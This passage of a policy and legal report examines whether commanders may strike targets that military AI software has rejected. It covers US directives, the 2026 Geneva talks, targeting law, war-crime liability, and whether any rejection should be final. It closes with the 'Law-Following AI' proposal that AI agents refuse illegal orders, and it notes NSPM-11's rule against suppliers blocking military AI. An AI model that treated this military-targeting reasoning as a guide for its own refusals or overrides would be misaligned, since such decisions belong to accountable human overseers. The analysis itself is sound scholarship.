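| The proposer, who stands by every proposal | 90 | 80 | 1.1 |
| One fresh reviewer | 63 | 20 | 3.15 |
| Two fresh reviewers with independent errors | 44 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Two reviewers, the second of whom always agrees with the first | 63 | 20 | 3.15 |

Arkin's two-person override could fall anywhere between the last two rows. It will be closer to the last row if the operator's superior sees only what the operator sends. Where time allows, someone from outside the unit with access to other sources would be a better second person than the superior.

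The best real figures on second reviewers again come from a hospital. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of the cases they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of the recommendations. About one reviewed override in 40 therefore led to an accepted change. Such reviews could be worthwhile if the rare errors are deadly, but the figures don't show whether the patients did better. A pharmacist can intervene after the prescription and before most of the harm, whereas the second reviewer of a strike has to finish before the weapon is released.

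According to *Dynamic screening* (2022), a mathematical study of selection in stages, adding one referee or stage may make the result worse, while adding several would probably improve it.

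## What do military policies and treaty talks say about overrides?

Most official texts on military AI address a human's power to stop an attack, but few address the power to attack after software has rejected the target. The clearest exception is the 2015 US instruction, described earlier, on no-strike lists and civilian-harm estimates.

Three questions bring out the difference:

1. Must a human be able to stop an attack?
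2. May a human attack after a rejection?
3. Must someone record that decision, or a second person approve it?

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers AI across the US security agencies. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a new US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon has not published. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) summarises the main international text, which diplomats agreed in Geneva in September 2026. Outlook India (2026) collects official statements from several other countries.

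| Text | Must a human be able to stop an attack? | May a human attack after a rejection? | Must someone record or approve that decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | For some weapons | Apparently yes, in one situation | No rule for individual strikes |
| US instruction on no-strike lists and harm estimates (2015) | Not its subject | Yes, with the right authority | Usually |
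| US memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | In general terms: systems must be "controllable" | Addressed only where the obstacle is a supplier | Not addressed |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Foresees human monitoring; the rest is not public | Not public | Not public |
| Geneva text (September 2026) | In general terms: the law requires human control and judgement | No known provision | No known provision; diplomats cut a reference to traceability |
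| China's statement (March 2026) | In general terms: weapons must stay under human control | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Israel's description of its procedure | In effect yes: a commander decides whether to strike | Not addressed | An officer approves every target, with no separate rule for rejected ones |

Of these texts, only the 2015 instruction is known to give a general answer to the second question, and several answer even the first loosely. A clause in Directive 3000.09 and the rule on suppliers in NSPM-11 are partial exceptions.

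### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The phrase also doesn't favour restraint, since a commander exercises judgement whether they attack the lorry despite its score of 0.58 or let it go.

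The directive's glossary uses "override" for what operators can do to an autonomous weapon that would otherwise carry on. Operators of an "operator-supervised" weapon must be able to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Other autonomous weapons don't need this feature, although three senior officials must normally approve them before development and again before use. For all AI in weapons, the Pentagon must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is a narrower power than being able to call off any particular attack.

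The closest thing to a rule on overrides is a design and testing requirement. Weapons must complete attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

Suppose a drone may attack rocket launchers inside a five-kilometre square for the next 20 minutes, and the launcher it is following drives out of the square. The drone can break off or refer the decision to its operator. If the operator tells it to continue, a human has overridden the software's rejection. The clause doesn't specify how senior the operator must be, whether a second person must agree, or whether anyone must keep a record. It names time and area but leaves the other limits open, so it is unclear whether a low recognition score would count as one.

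The directive mainly aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon hits people or objects that its commanders or operators did not intend to target, or causes unacceptable collateral damage. This definition suits an override less well than a weapon that goes astray, because the commander deliberately chose the lorry, even if it turns out to have been carrying pipes. The glossary also makes clear that minimising failures does not mean never attacking. The Pentagon evidently sees a downside to holding fire in some cases, which is a reason to let people correct a wrong rejection.

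### A revision that has not appeared

The directive may soon change. NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year after that. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report, notes that no new version was public at the end of September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December.

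The White House memorandum requires the update to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, or disable or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

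This is the supplier rule in the table. If a company could block a model from assessing targets, the armed forces could not override its refusal. The memorandum is meant to prevent that. A refusal that comes from a model's training might also count as preventing use, but the memorandum seems to be aimed at companies that restrict their products, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum does not affect rejections that come from the military's own no-strike lists, harm estimates or recognition software.

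Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. The people who review an override would therefore belong to the same organisation as the person who made it.

The unpublished doctrine points towards fewer human decisions. According to NDTV, it describes humans initiating actions today and AI initiating them in future systems "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same story, mentions a warning against relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control. Such a warning could support a commander's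 decision to override a doubtful rejection or to refuse a doubtful recommendation.

The last public edition of the doctrine, from 2018, comes closer to answering the second question. It states that intelligence agencies' doubts about a target do not restrict a commander's authority to attack it. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in September 2024 and April 2026, but those editions are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether that sentence is still there or now covers software.

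### "Humans make decisions"

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," as Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official told CNN that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully.

Taken literally, Hegseth's statement implies that software rejections are advisory, because a binding rejection would take part of the decision away from humans. He may not have meant that, since he was answering worries that AI chooses whom to kill. A system that can only prevent attacks would be consistent with his next sentence, that AI "is not making lethal decisions". Under these statements, commanders cannot pass responsibility to the software, whether they override a rejection or accept a bad recommendation.

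### Who would notice an override?

In the passages quoted in press reports, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mostly about speed. It calls for an "AI-first" force, and Military Times reports that this means redesigning military workflows around what current AI can do. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a speech from the same month in which Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". These statements don't forbid logging overrides, but they give programme managers little reason to add a step that slows people down.

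The offices that might ask for such a step are weak. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 military AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. The main results, as KJZZ reports them, were:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
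- Four said the requirements for their system did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 is a small sample from a portfolio of more than 300. The third answer is still worrying because, without monitoring, nobody would learn how often crews override rejections or how often they were right to do so.

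The principles come from a 2021 memo, which the GAO's Alissa Czyz described as a signal of what officials should do, not a formal instruction. The division that teaches staff about the principles had permission in 2023 to hire 10 people but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to fix the shortage but had not done so by late October.

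Oversight of civilian harm has similar gaps. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the senior committee steering this work had stopped meeting, in addition to the loss of staff and data systems described earlier. The Pentagon must send Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties, but the law does not specifically require it to disclose whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International has proposed adding that requirement. The report could still omit whether the AI had recommended or rejected the strike, so a separate entry for overrides would be more useful.

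In an emergency, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes the requirement that the Pentagon notify Congress of such waivers. This requirement applies to the approval of a type of weapon, and there is no known equivalent for a commander who overrides a rejection during a mission.

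ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on equipment for defending against drones. Any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo covers human approvals rather than software that rejects targets, but it shows that the Pentagon does not consider a signed explanation too burdensome to require. A similar rule for overrides would instead require an explanation from the person who goes ahead after the software rejects a target.

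### Britain, China and Israel

Britain's general rules for military AI are in JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It covers AI across all of defence, so a rule about who may approve a particular strike is more likely to be in targeting policy. Under the British targeting practice described earlier, someone with the right authority must accept any remaining risk to civilians. A strike with a high harm estimate can therefore still be approved, which is close to the US approach.

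Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises British plans for autonomous targeting over human control, civilian casualties and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure also affects the third question, because even if British forces logged every override, they could not tell which ones had been mistakes unless they also recorded who was killed.

China and Israel have made official statements about human control, but neither country has explained in them what happens after a rejection. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons using AI must remain under human control. According to Outlook India's summary of the Israeli army's description, analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. This gives at least two people a chance to stop an attack, but the description does not cover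 whether a red signal from the software would change the procedure if both of them want to strike the target.

### What diplomats cut in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement.

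The role of humans was one of the last points in dispute. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, records the chair presenting a revised draft with a day and a half left. The chair set aside paragraphs 34 to 37, on the human role, for an informal meeting that evening. Several delegations, including Canada and South Korea, were ready to accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it a minimum basis and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

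More cuts followed. Adevărul reports that the United States and Russia spent about 15 hours pressing for changes on the last day. The UN switched off its cameras, and officials asked civil society groups to leave the room. The American and Russian delegations each had about 10 lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters on 4 September, cites diplomats who said Washington had formally lobbied at least six countries over the draft. One diplomat saw this as an effort to reach consensus.

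The states reached agreement early on 5 September. Human Rights Watch welcomes the final text for stating that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and for restricting weapons that cannot comply. But the text no longer mentions ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of autonomous weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* notes that the agreement is non-binding and that Washington had wanted flexibility on human judgement.

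The cut that attracted the most attention removed a requirement that a human verify AI-identified targets before a strike. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, another summary of the Washington Post's reporting, treats this as the most worrying change, though Human Rights Watch's list of cuts doesn't include it. The concern is reasonable for weapons that choose their own targets.

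This requirement would have changed little for overrides, though, because it applied to targets that the software had accepted, not to rejected ones like the lorry. The commander could have satisfied a rule requiring human verification by looking at the video and deciding that it showed a launcher. To restrict the commander, the text would have needed a rule for rejected targets, such as requiring a second approval when the software and the human disagree.

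Removing the traceability requirement may matter more. If a weapon's decisions are traceable, investigators can work out afterwards why it made them. A broad version of the requirement could have covered the score, the rejection and the name of the person who overrode it, but a narrow one might have covered only how engineers built and tested the system, so the effect of removing it is uncertain.

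### Two more years of talks

The treaty's members met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected over procedure, and the final session ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November.

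The conference gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an international instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a treaty, which 163 states had urged in a UN committee a month earlier.

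The new mandate gives supporters of a rule on overrides until 2028 to propose one. They would first have to show that the subject belongs in these talks, then persuade the same governments that shortened the September text.

### Why screening software may fall outside the rules

Software that only screens targets is not usually defined as an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack. According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross notes that using AI only for intelligence analysis does not necessarily make a system an autonomous weapon.

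Another reason overrides fall outside the definition is that a human selects the target, as when a commander orders an attack on a particular lorry that the software has rejected. The override therefore makes the strike less autonomous, so rules meant to guarantee human control offer little basis for objecting to it. The main exception is an autonomous weapon whose supervisor orders it to attack a target it has rejected. Even then, the weapon would fall under the definition because of what it can do on its own, not because of the override.

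Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap, although it reaches further than the Geneva talks. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and it includes weapons that use software to identify or prioritise targets. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, unarmed platforms, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones. Three versions of the lorry case show the effect:

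- **The recognition software runs on the armed drone.** It is probably part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon must test it under realistic conditions, and its screen must be understandable to trained operators.
- **The same software runs on a computer at headquarters.** It is probably not a weapon system, so these requirements don't apply. (Someone could argue that the computer forms part of a larger weapon system, since the directive leaves that definition to a separate military dictionary.)
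- **The software runs at headquarters and the crew guides a laser-guided missile to the lorry.** The munition is outside the directive too.

Where the software runs also affects who can loosen its settings. If engineers substantially change the algorithms or intended targets of an approved autonomous weapon, it may need a new senior review. Lowering its confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 might count as such a change. The directive would not require a review of the same adjustment to software at headquarters, even though it could affect many more strikes.

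CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system and updating the definition of autonomous weapons to match. This is attractive because software at headquarters can influence thousands of attacks, whereas a faulty drone may affect only one. But it is hard to decide which parts to include, because a kill chain also contains maps, databases and message systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over wholesale change, but agrees that people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have no agreed definition.

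A wider definition of a weapon would give the analyst who sees the 0.58 score better-tested software and clearer screens. It would not decide whether the commander may ignore the score or who must be told, because the directive does not answer those questions in general, even for the weapons it already covers. That would need a separate rule, which could apply to headquarters software without changing the definition of a weapon. The 2015 instruction already works this way, since it regulates a staff procedure regardless of which weapon the force uses.

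Diplomats could also take up the subject at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which cover military AI beyond weapons. However, CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign the declaration at the February 2026 meeting in Spain.

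## Is it lawful to strike a target that the software rejected?

Striking a target that the software rejected can be lawful. No treaty gives a software rejection legal force, so the strike's lawfulness depends on what the target is, what the attacker knew, including the rejection, and what the attacker did to find out.

The law of armed conflict binds both states and people. Its rules mainly address states, but a few imply a responsible human, according to the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems*. One of these is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which places some duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland and Austria once read this phrase as covering only senior commanders, but Sari finds that most states now reject that limit. Britain's manual extends the duty to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative,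 if that soldier has any discretion over the attack, as anyone who can override a rejection does.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the duty to verify targets is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty. According to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), this duty probably covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

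### Verifying the target

Article 57(2)(a) requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective and that the protocol doesn't prohibit attacking it. Sari divides this duty into four elements, which apply to the lorry as follows:

1. **Gathering information.** The video, the score of 0.58 and the patrol's report all count. The commander can't leave out the score because it is unwelcome.
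2. **Assessing its reliability.** The analyst's argument that the tarpaulin lowered the score belongs here, and so does the question of how well the patrol could see.
3. **Legal characterisation.** This is the easy part, because a rocket launcher is a military objective by its nature.
4. **Individuation.** The commander must confirm that this particular vehicle is a lawful target.

The commander's case is weakest on identifying the individual vehicle. The patrol saw rockets fired from this road an hour ago, but it did not necessarily see this lorry. Sari likewise argues, using almost the same example, that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. A report about the road therefore only partly answers a low score for the vehicle.

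The duty concerns the attacker's conduct, not the result, so a commander who made every feasible check could satisfy it even if the lorry he destroyed turned out to be carrying pipes. The drafters dropped a proposal that attackers must "ensure" they had identified the target correctly, because they thought it unrealistic. Attackers may consider the danger to their own troops of collecting more information, and the other demands on scarce drones and analysts. Four minutes may be too short to bring in a second drone, but it is probably long enough to radio the patrol and ask what the launcher looked like. A commander who had time to call but didn't could breach the duty even if the lorry turned out to be a launcher.

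Attackers must keep verifying a target until the attack begins. The Danish and Norwegian manuals specify that putting a target on an approved list is not enough, so if the software rejects a target after it was approved, the attackers must reconsider whether they can lawfully strike it.

### How much doubt is too much?

Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. This rule fits a clinic better than the lorry, because the doubt is about what the lorry is, not how someone is using it. Article 50(1) still applies to the people in the cab.

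The protocol doesn't define doubt, and states interpret the term differently. The table uses Sari's survey and the invented figures from earlier, in which the patrol's report raised the chance that the lorry is a launcher to about 86%.

| Source | Standard | Could the commander attack at 86%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Even slight doubt requires more information | Not yet |
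| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | Unclear |
| Britain | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial | Depends on whether a one-in-seven chance of error is substantial |
| Norway | More likely than not | Yes |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation | Probably, if the commander really believes it |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC's version as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari thinks that it is a mistake to look for any fixed threshold, and that the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by misidentification. This view is close to the earlier calculation, in which a commander needs less certainty when missing the launcher would have very serious consequences. The ICRC's version leaves much less room for that trade-off.

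The software's threshold of 0.80 is therefore not a legal boundary. According to Sari, a system that holds fire below a set confidence level gives effect to the presumption, because it does not treat the object as a military objective. A commander who overrides the system still needs evidence to overcome the presumption. A commander who attacks at 0.58 might disobey an order without breaking the law of armed conflict, and one who attacks at 0.83 might break the law if other evidence shows that the lorry is civilian.

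### When the attacker must call it off

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters gave separate duties to those who plan an attack and those who launch it because earlier observations may be partly wrong and circumstances may change.

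"Apparent" seems to require more than doubt, so a "cannot tell" rejection would rarely be enough on its own. A match with a hospital's coordinates could be enough, and so could a missile camera detecting a red cross on a roof. Even after overriding one rejection, the crew has to consider a new one that arrives while they can still divert the missile in flight.

A harm estimate above the casualty limit doesn't automatically make an attack unlawful. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) quotes Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer, who said that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions and "definitely wouldn't be" on others. A senior officer may therefore be right to approve a strike that exceeds the limit, and a strike within it may be unlawful.

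### Two rejections, one reasonable commander

Courts and military lawyers usually judge targeting decisions by asking what a reasonable commander could have concluded at the time. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader, appeal judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the enemy was using the object for military action. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, calls the reasonable commander a relatively subjective standard that leaves commanders significant room for judgment.

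Suppose the lorry still scores 0.58, but a second drone has followed it continuously since the patrol watched it fire. A reasonable commander could override this rejection because the new evidence concerns this exact vehicle, doesn't depend on the camera that produced the low score, and is much stronger than the score. The commander would still have to consider the nearby houses. With only the original report of rockets from the road, the case for overriding would be much less clear, and a reasonable commander would probably contact the patrol first.

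Suppose staff propose striking a building because an informant reported fighters there last week. The software identifies the building as a hospital, and the commander has no new information. A reasonable commander would not attack. The commander has no evidence that the hospital has closed or that the database is wrong, though either might be true. The informant's report isn't enough to justify the strike, because the fighters could be patients. Even if the enemy were misusing the hospital, the attacker would normally have to give a warning first.

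In the Strugar case, the Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar approach to the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The defence could not rely on a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been there. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

The Cove (2026), an Australian Army professional journal, proposes a script for legal officers whose first question is whether the evidence shows a lawful target "independent of the AI". That question separates these two cases well, because the answer is yes for the lorry that the second drone followed and no for the hospital. The script is for targets that AI recommends, and the journal says that Australia has published no operational standard for those decisions.

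What counts as reasonable could also change. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that very fast targeting, if it becomes normal, may lower expectations about which precautions are feasible. Similarly, if every unit overrides the same warning, doing so may start to look reasonable.

### Must a commander use the software at all?

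The argument for a duty to use the software starts from the words "everything feasible". A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the legal standard when it makes additional precautions feasible. On this view, a force that has a reliable check for hospitals but leaves it off has less excuse than a force without one.

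The argument against requiring commanders to use the software is that having a tool doesn't make it useful. The ICRC notes that some people expect decision-support systems to help forces comply with the law by analysing more information more quickly. But software that fails in snow is little help there, and a slow check might give a launcher time to fire. Sari argues that, other things being equal, humans must verify the target where this is feasible and they can do it with more confidence than a machine. By the same reasoning, the commander should use the software where it is better than the alternatives or catches errors they miss.

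That position seems the most convincing, but it makes the duty depend on test results that armed forces rarely publish. The duty also applies to people who work long before the strike. Wolf argues that attackers must take precautions at every stage, including when they choose the method for classifying targets and the features it relies on. Leaving a check out of the system, or setting its threshold very low, could therefore breach the duty before anyone has seen a target.

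Ignoring a rejection is probably a breach if the commander dismisses it unread when reading it would have taken five seconds, because that falls short of doing everything feasible. But a commander who reads the rejection, compares it with other evidence and disagrees is assessing reliability, which the duty requires. No court seems to have ruled on this point.

### When an override becomes a crime

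A state can breach the duty to verify without any individual having committed a war crime. A criminal conviction also requires proof of the accused's state of mind, and courts have differed on what state of mind is enough.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge by default. A person has knowledge if they are aware of a relevant fact, or aware that a result will follow in the normal course of events. Scharf and Bazzy note that recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is usually not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal required less for attacks on civilians. In the 2003 Galić case, its judges held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly does so "wilfully", which was enough for the crime.

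The difference matters most for the lorry, because the score shows at most that the commander knew of a risk. If the lorry was carrying pipes, the ICC would be unlikely to convict a commander who honestly believed it was a launcher. Under the Galić standard, a prosecutor could argue that attacking with almost no other evidence was reckless. For the hospital, the rejection could satisfy even the stricter test, because the commander knew from it what the building was.

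The commander would probably plead a mistake of fact, claiming to have seen the word "hospital" but believed the entry was out of date. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake excludes responsibility if it means that the accused lacked the necessary intent or knowledge. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, although judges will find an unreasonable one harder to accept. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) explains that, without intent or knowledge, accidents involving military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes. The article responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who sees no difference between such accidents and a soldier's honest mistake.

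Real cases can depend on this distinction. *Mistakes in War* (2024) cites the US strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which the US commander called a mistake. Lawyers have since disputed whether recklessness should have been enough to make it a war crime.

A commander who overrides a rejection can't claim to have trusted the machine, a defence available to people who follow it. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, examines whether too much trust in a machine could mean that an operator lacks the mental element of a crime. In 2003, for example, a US Patriot crew trusted a system that had mistaken a British aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and killed the two people on board. Coco thinks criminal responsibility is easy to see when an operator recognises that a machine is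 wrongly targeting something protected and deliberately lets it continue. Overriding a rejection that one knows to be correct is at least as deliberate.

### What the record can prove

A log can show when the rejection appeared and who dismissed it, but not whether that person read it or what they believed. A rejection message that reads "Protected: hospital" is much stronger evidence of knowledge than one that reads "0.58". A generic warning that appears on every target proves very little.

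Investigators can also use records to clear people. If the commander wrote "second drone has tracked this vehicle since launch" before firing, they can check the claim against the video. A reason supplied a week later is much less persuasive. Scharf and Bazzy warn that investigators may struggle to reconstruct what a system did if it has changed since the strike, so the force also needs to keep the software version and its settings. The Cove proposes recording the model, its confidence score and the evidence used to verify each AI-derived strike. Keeping the same records would work equally well for rejections.

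### How responsibility reaches superiors

A superior who orders or approves the override can be directly responsible for the attack. Command responsibility also covers superiors who took no part in it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if forces under their effective control commit crimes, the commanders knew or should have known, and they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. There has to be an underlying crime, so a subordinate's honest mistake isn't enough.

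The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether the superior "had reason to know", which required some information that put the superior on notice. A monthly report showing that a unit keeps overriding hospital warnings would clearly be enough. If nobody compiles such reports, a superior might escape liability under the tribunal's test. That is harder under a "should have known" test because commanders also have a duty to seek out information reasonably available to them, as Scharf and Bazzy point out. Woodcock and Dorsey apply similar reasoning to the strike on the school in Minab, where analysts had reportedly flagged problems years earlier.

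Scharf and Bazzy would extend command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" that commanders must train and monitor. This idea is unnecessary for most overrides, because a human subordinate made the decision. It is more relevant when a superior lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50, the software then passes civilian lorries, and the crew attacks them in good faith. Ordinary command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and the crew may have committed none. Prosecutors would then have to show that the superior had the necessary intent or knowledge when changing the setting.

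## Should any rejection be final?

Very few rejections should be final, meaning that nobody can override them in time to carry out the strike. There is little reason to make the lorry's rejection final, because its score of 0.58 means only that the software can't tell what the lorry is. The case is much stronger for a working hospital, though even there a final rejection has drawbacks, and somebody must be able to correct the list of hospitals.

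### Why keep the override?

One argument against making any rejection final is that commanders must be free to overrule the software. The law holds them responsible for the attacks they order, and people can fairly answer only for what they were able to decide. Michael Carey of the American Society for AI defends part of this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), arguing that responsibility must attach to a judgement the commander actually makes.

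But a binding rejection prevents the attack, so the commander has no attack to answer for. Holding fire can still cause harm, such as the deaths of soldiers killed by a launcher that the commander could not destroy. It would be unfair to blame the commander for those deaths, but the people who made the rejection binding could answer for them. Commanders already work within limits that others set, such as rules of engagement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation's view that human judgement "can be implemented through the use of automation". On that view, a commander who sets a binding limit the night before has still exercised judgement.

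A stronger argument for allowing overrides is that software makes mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, such as snow. If the rejection is final, nobody can correct the mistake, even when the analyst can see that a tarpaulin caused it. Snow and smoke confuse people too, so the argument supports an override only where the person has evidence that the software lacks. Lowrance and colleagues propose a design in which a low score passes the decision to a person, which seems right for any inconclusive assessment.

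Some decisions also depend on factors that software may be bad at weighing. In British targeting, according to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In the essay's example, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and is about to disappear. Software could usefully warn that a strike would wreck the talks, but making that warning final would let whoever programmed the software make a political decision.

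Deception, such as a red cross painted on a launcher, is another reason to keep the override. But if crews attack marked vehicles whenever they suspect a trick, they will also hit real ambulances.

The need for an override is most urgent when troops are under attack. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) warns that a weapon that wrongly refuses a lawful target could endanger the allies who rely on it. If a strike is the only way to save the troops and there is no time to consult anyone, an override is the only remedy. However, people can wrongly believe they are under attack, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. An exception for self-defence is therefore safer if it requires incoming fire and a known source, not just a feeling of danger. The need for an override also depends on what other weapons the troops have, since they can still use rifles or mortars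 when the drone is locked.

### Why take it away?

When people are rushed, frightened or angry about friends who have just died, they may be both more eager to override a rejection and less able to judge whether they should. Arkin takes a similar view of soldiers, which is why he hopes machines would follow the rules when people don't.

The evidence for this is patchy. Haste reportedly played a part before the Minab strike, but there seems to be no published measurement of how anger affects overrides, and volunteers in the drone experiment leaned towards restraint. Pressure can also be a sign of real danger, which the people who wrote the rule did not face when writing it. At most, the argument shows that an angry person shouldn't decide alone, and adding a calm second person could solve that problem without making the rejection final.

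Another argument is that a check does little to restrain someone who can switch it off. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) discusses machines that deliberately refuse commands, such as a robot taxi that won't make an illegal U-turn. It assumes a chain of command that lets the user who gave the order override the machine's objection. With a drone, the commander who wants the strike would then decide whether to heed the objection.

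Warnings that people can dismiss are still useful against honest mistakes, which are probably more common than deliberate crimes. A commander who didn't know about the clinic will be glad of the warning. But a commander who knows and doesn't care will dismiss it, so restraining that commander requires a rejection that only someone else can override.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

The fullest recent case for such a lock comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*. They are concerned with future AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, including, in government, operating military drones. An agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its user is an "AI henchman". A law-following AI is also loyal to its user, but refuses illegal orders and illegal methods. The argument runs as follows:

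1. Governments need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and their possible refusal is a safeguard against abuse.
2. Replacing these people with AI henchmen would remove the safeguard.
3. The threat of punishment would not replace it. An AI agent has no fear of prison, and legal immunities often protect governments and officials from being sued.
4. The law should therefore require AI agents in sensitive government roles to refuse illegal orders by design, and to pass a test of this before anyone deploys them.

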